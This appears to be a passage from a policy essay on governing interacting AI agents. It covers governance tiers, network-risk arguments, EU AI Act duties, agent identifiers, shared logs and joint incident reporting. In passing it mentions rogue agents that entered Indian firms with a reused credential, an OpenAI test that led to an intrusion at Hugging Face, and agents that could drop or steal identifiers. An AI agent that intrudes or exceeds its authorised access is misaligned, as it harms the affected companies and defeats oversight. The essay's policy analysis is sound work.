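Reid and colleagues propose classifying connected agents by the rules they share instead of by product or industry. The tiers are singular governance, where one organisation governs the agents; federated governance, where the members of a marketplace, for example, accept the same rules; and open environments, where agents deal with strangers.

They examine four practices that become harder when agents interact: attribution, oversight, authorisation and evaluation. Attribution and oversight have the same meanings as before. Authorisation means ensuring that each agent, including one created by another agent, acts with a mandate from someone entitled to give it. Evaluation means establishing whether the system is fit for its purpose, before and after release. These definitions imply the following differences across the three tiers.

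| Practice | One organisation | Several under shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Search one's own logs | Combine records that members hold | Find out who owns the other agent, if possible |
| Authorisation | Set each agent's permissions directly | Recognise mandates that other members have given | Verify every claim of authority or refuse it |
| Oversight | See and stop any agent | Stop one's own agents and ask others to stop theirs | Stop one's own agents and block the rest |
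| Evaluation | Test the assembled system | Arrange joint tests | Test against simulated strangers |

The loan chain could belong to any of the tiers. If the lender runs all five components on its own computers, the chain has singular governance, though the lender may not understand what its suppliers built. If the suppliers run the components as services under a common agreement, the chain is federated. If an applicant uses a personal AI agent to negotiate with the lender's customer agent, part of the chain is in an open environment. The AI Act classifies the credit model the same way in all three cases, although the lender's ability to stop a fault varies between them.

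Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. That describes companies that deploy agents, but not companies affected by others' agents. Neither the Indian firms that rogue agents entered nor WorkOS had made that choice. A company with no agents of its own may still need the defences meant for an open environment.

### Regulating AI as a network of networks

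In *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy*, the legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry objected in early 2024 to the AI Act's focus on the field in which a system operates. Her argument starts with infrastructure failures. In September 2003, a power failure in Italy disabled parts of the internet, including a control system that supervised the electricity grid, and losing that system made the power failure worse. The disruption spread to railways, health care and financial services. In Cyprus in 2011, an explosion disabled the electricity system, and the water supply collapsed with it.

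She argues that AI errors can cross between networks in a similar way. A language model in a search engine or an e-mail program may not count as high-risk, but its false statements can reach a hospital. They can also enter the web pages used to train the next generation of models, and then reappear more prominently. On this view, a regulator cannot judge a system's risk from its own field alone.

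Shur-Ofry proposes that regulators assess a system's risk partly by how connected it is. She also wants them to be able to add high-risk categories quickly, and wants them to give extra scrutiny to the few models on which many others depend.

She identifies a real weakness in the classification, as the exempt parts of the loan chain show. The evidence for how much connections add to the risk is weaker. She relies partly on a model by Buldyrev and colleagues that is a poor fit for one-way dependence on an AI supplier, and in the sandpile model some links reduced large cascades. The number of links would also be a poor criterion, because a payment agent with one link to a bank account can do more damage than a search tool that reads 1,000 websites.

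Declared connections can also be wrong. Shur-Ofry considers closed systems less risky, but a regulator that relied on OpenAI's intended design would have wrongly classified the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion as isolated.

Her proposal for heavily used models is easier to apply, because the law already has ways to measure reach that don't require a complete map of the links. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it. That impact is one of the factors in deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. Under DORA, regulators deciding whether a supplier is critical take into account how many financial firms rely on it and how easily they could replace it.

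### Whether the existing texts are enough

The AI Act arguably already covers interactions and lacks only standards and enforcement. Besides Article 72, the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. The provider's technical documentation must also describe how the system interacts with other hardware and software, including other AI systems. A technical standard could turn these general duties into specific tests, such as feeding a credit model the errors that a document-reading system typically makes.

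Older failures also suggest that enforcement matters. Knight Capital broke a rule that already applied to it, and FirstEnergy violated standards that carried no fines. New duties would not have helped much in either case if nobody had checked compliance. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems have not taken effect yet, so there is no record of how well they work.

But enforcement works only against someone who has broken a rule, and all five suppliers in the loan chain could be complying. A standard on how to analyse interactions would help the credit model's supplier only if the other suppliers gave it matching records, and suppliers outside the high-risk category have no general duty to provide them. So the reply is convincing for interactions that one provider can observe, but much less convincing for effects that appear only across the whole chain. A short addition to the law could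 deal with those effects by making whoever takes the final decision responsible for testing the combined result.

### Agent identifiers

Even a willing lender or website needs a way to tell whose agent did what. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues discuss giving each instance of an AI system an identifier that other systems can check, with information about the system and its history. In one method, the agent's operator signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the website checks the signature against a public directory.

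Identifiers would help most when an agent that follows the rules makes a mistake. A shop that received 500 mistaken orders, for example, could contact the agent's operator the same day. Identifiers would help less against intrusions, since an agent that uses a stolen password can also leave out its identifier or steal someone else's. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that attribution was slow, but they don't show whether identifiers would have made it faster.

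A permanent identifier also lets websites track a person's agent across sites. Operators could use a different identifier for each site and reveal which ones belong to the same agent only if a court or regulator demands it. But the operator or registry would then hold a sensitive record of everyone's agents.

Identifying AI agents can harm competition, as one dispute already shows. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's Comet agent shopped on Amazon while disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business. A shop that can identify every agent can also block those that compete with its own, so a rule that requires identifiers may need a companion rule on when a website can refuse agents.

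### Shared logs

Companies can share logs without putting everything in one database. Each company can keep its own full log, attach a common task number, and disclose the relevant entries after a failure. The Hugging Face case offers some support for this approach, since a few matching details were enough.

Web security offers a stronger precedent. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and since 2013 companies have recorded certificates in logs that anyone can inspect. In 2015, Google found through these logs that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. Chrome later began to reject new certificates that were missing from the logs, which gave issuers a strong reason to take part. But certificates are short, standardised and already public, whereas an agent's log can contain a customer's income, medical details or private messages.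 The US audit trail for share trading faced years of delays and disputes over cost and personal data, even though its records are much more regular in format than agents' messages.

Shared numbering must also be very reliable. If each of the five loan components correctly attaches the number to 95% of applications, and the components' errors are independent, all five records match for only about 77% of applications (0.95^5). If the 23% missing from an end-to-end test for bias are mostly unusual applications, the test could give the wrong answer.

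Detailed logs can reveal a firm's prices, customers and volume of business to its rivals. In 1992, the European Commission ruled that tractor makers in the UK had restricted competition by exchanging detailed sales data, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 1998. An independent body that matches the records and returns only the combined result would reduce this problem. For the loan chain, it could report the numbers of creditworthy applicants and signed loans in each group without showing the suppliers one another's data.

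### Joint incident reports

Authorities could also let all the companies involved in a failure file one report, or collect their separate reports in one place. At present, a failure that involves a bank, a credit model and a general-purpose model could lead to three reports under three sets of rules, with different deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one purpose of incident reports is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. The Commission also asked for comments on how these reports should fit with other reporting rules (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

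The Indian cases suggest that collecting reports centrally can help, because a single developer's report might not have shown CERT-In that agents in separate operations were reusing the same credential.

In aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US pilots, controllers and others since 1976, and the US regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The system has received roughly two million reports, which have led to many safety alerts. Its effect on accidents is hard to separate from the effects of better aircraft, training and traffic control. AI companies might report more under similar protection, but the public would need some assurance that companies could not use it to avoid responsibility for serious harm.

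Joint reporting probably harms privacy and competition less than shared logs do, because a regulator can keep reports confidential and publish only general warnings. But if the companies write the report together, they may agree on an account that suits them all. Having each company file its own report before a joint analysis would preserve any disagreement about the cause.
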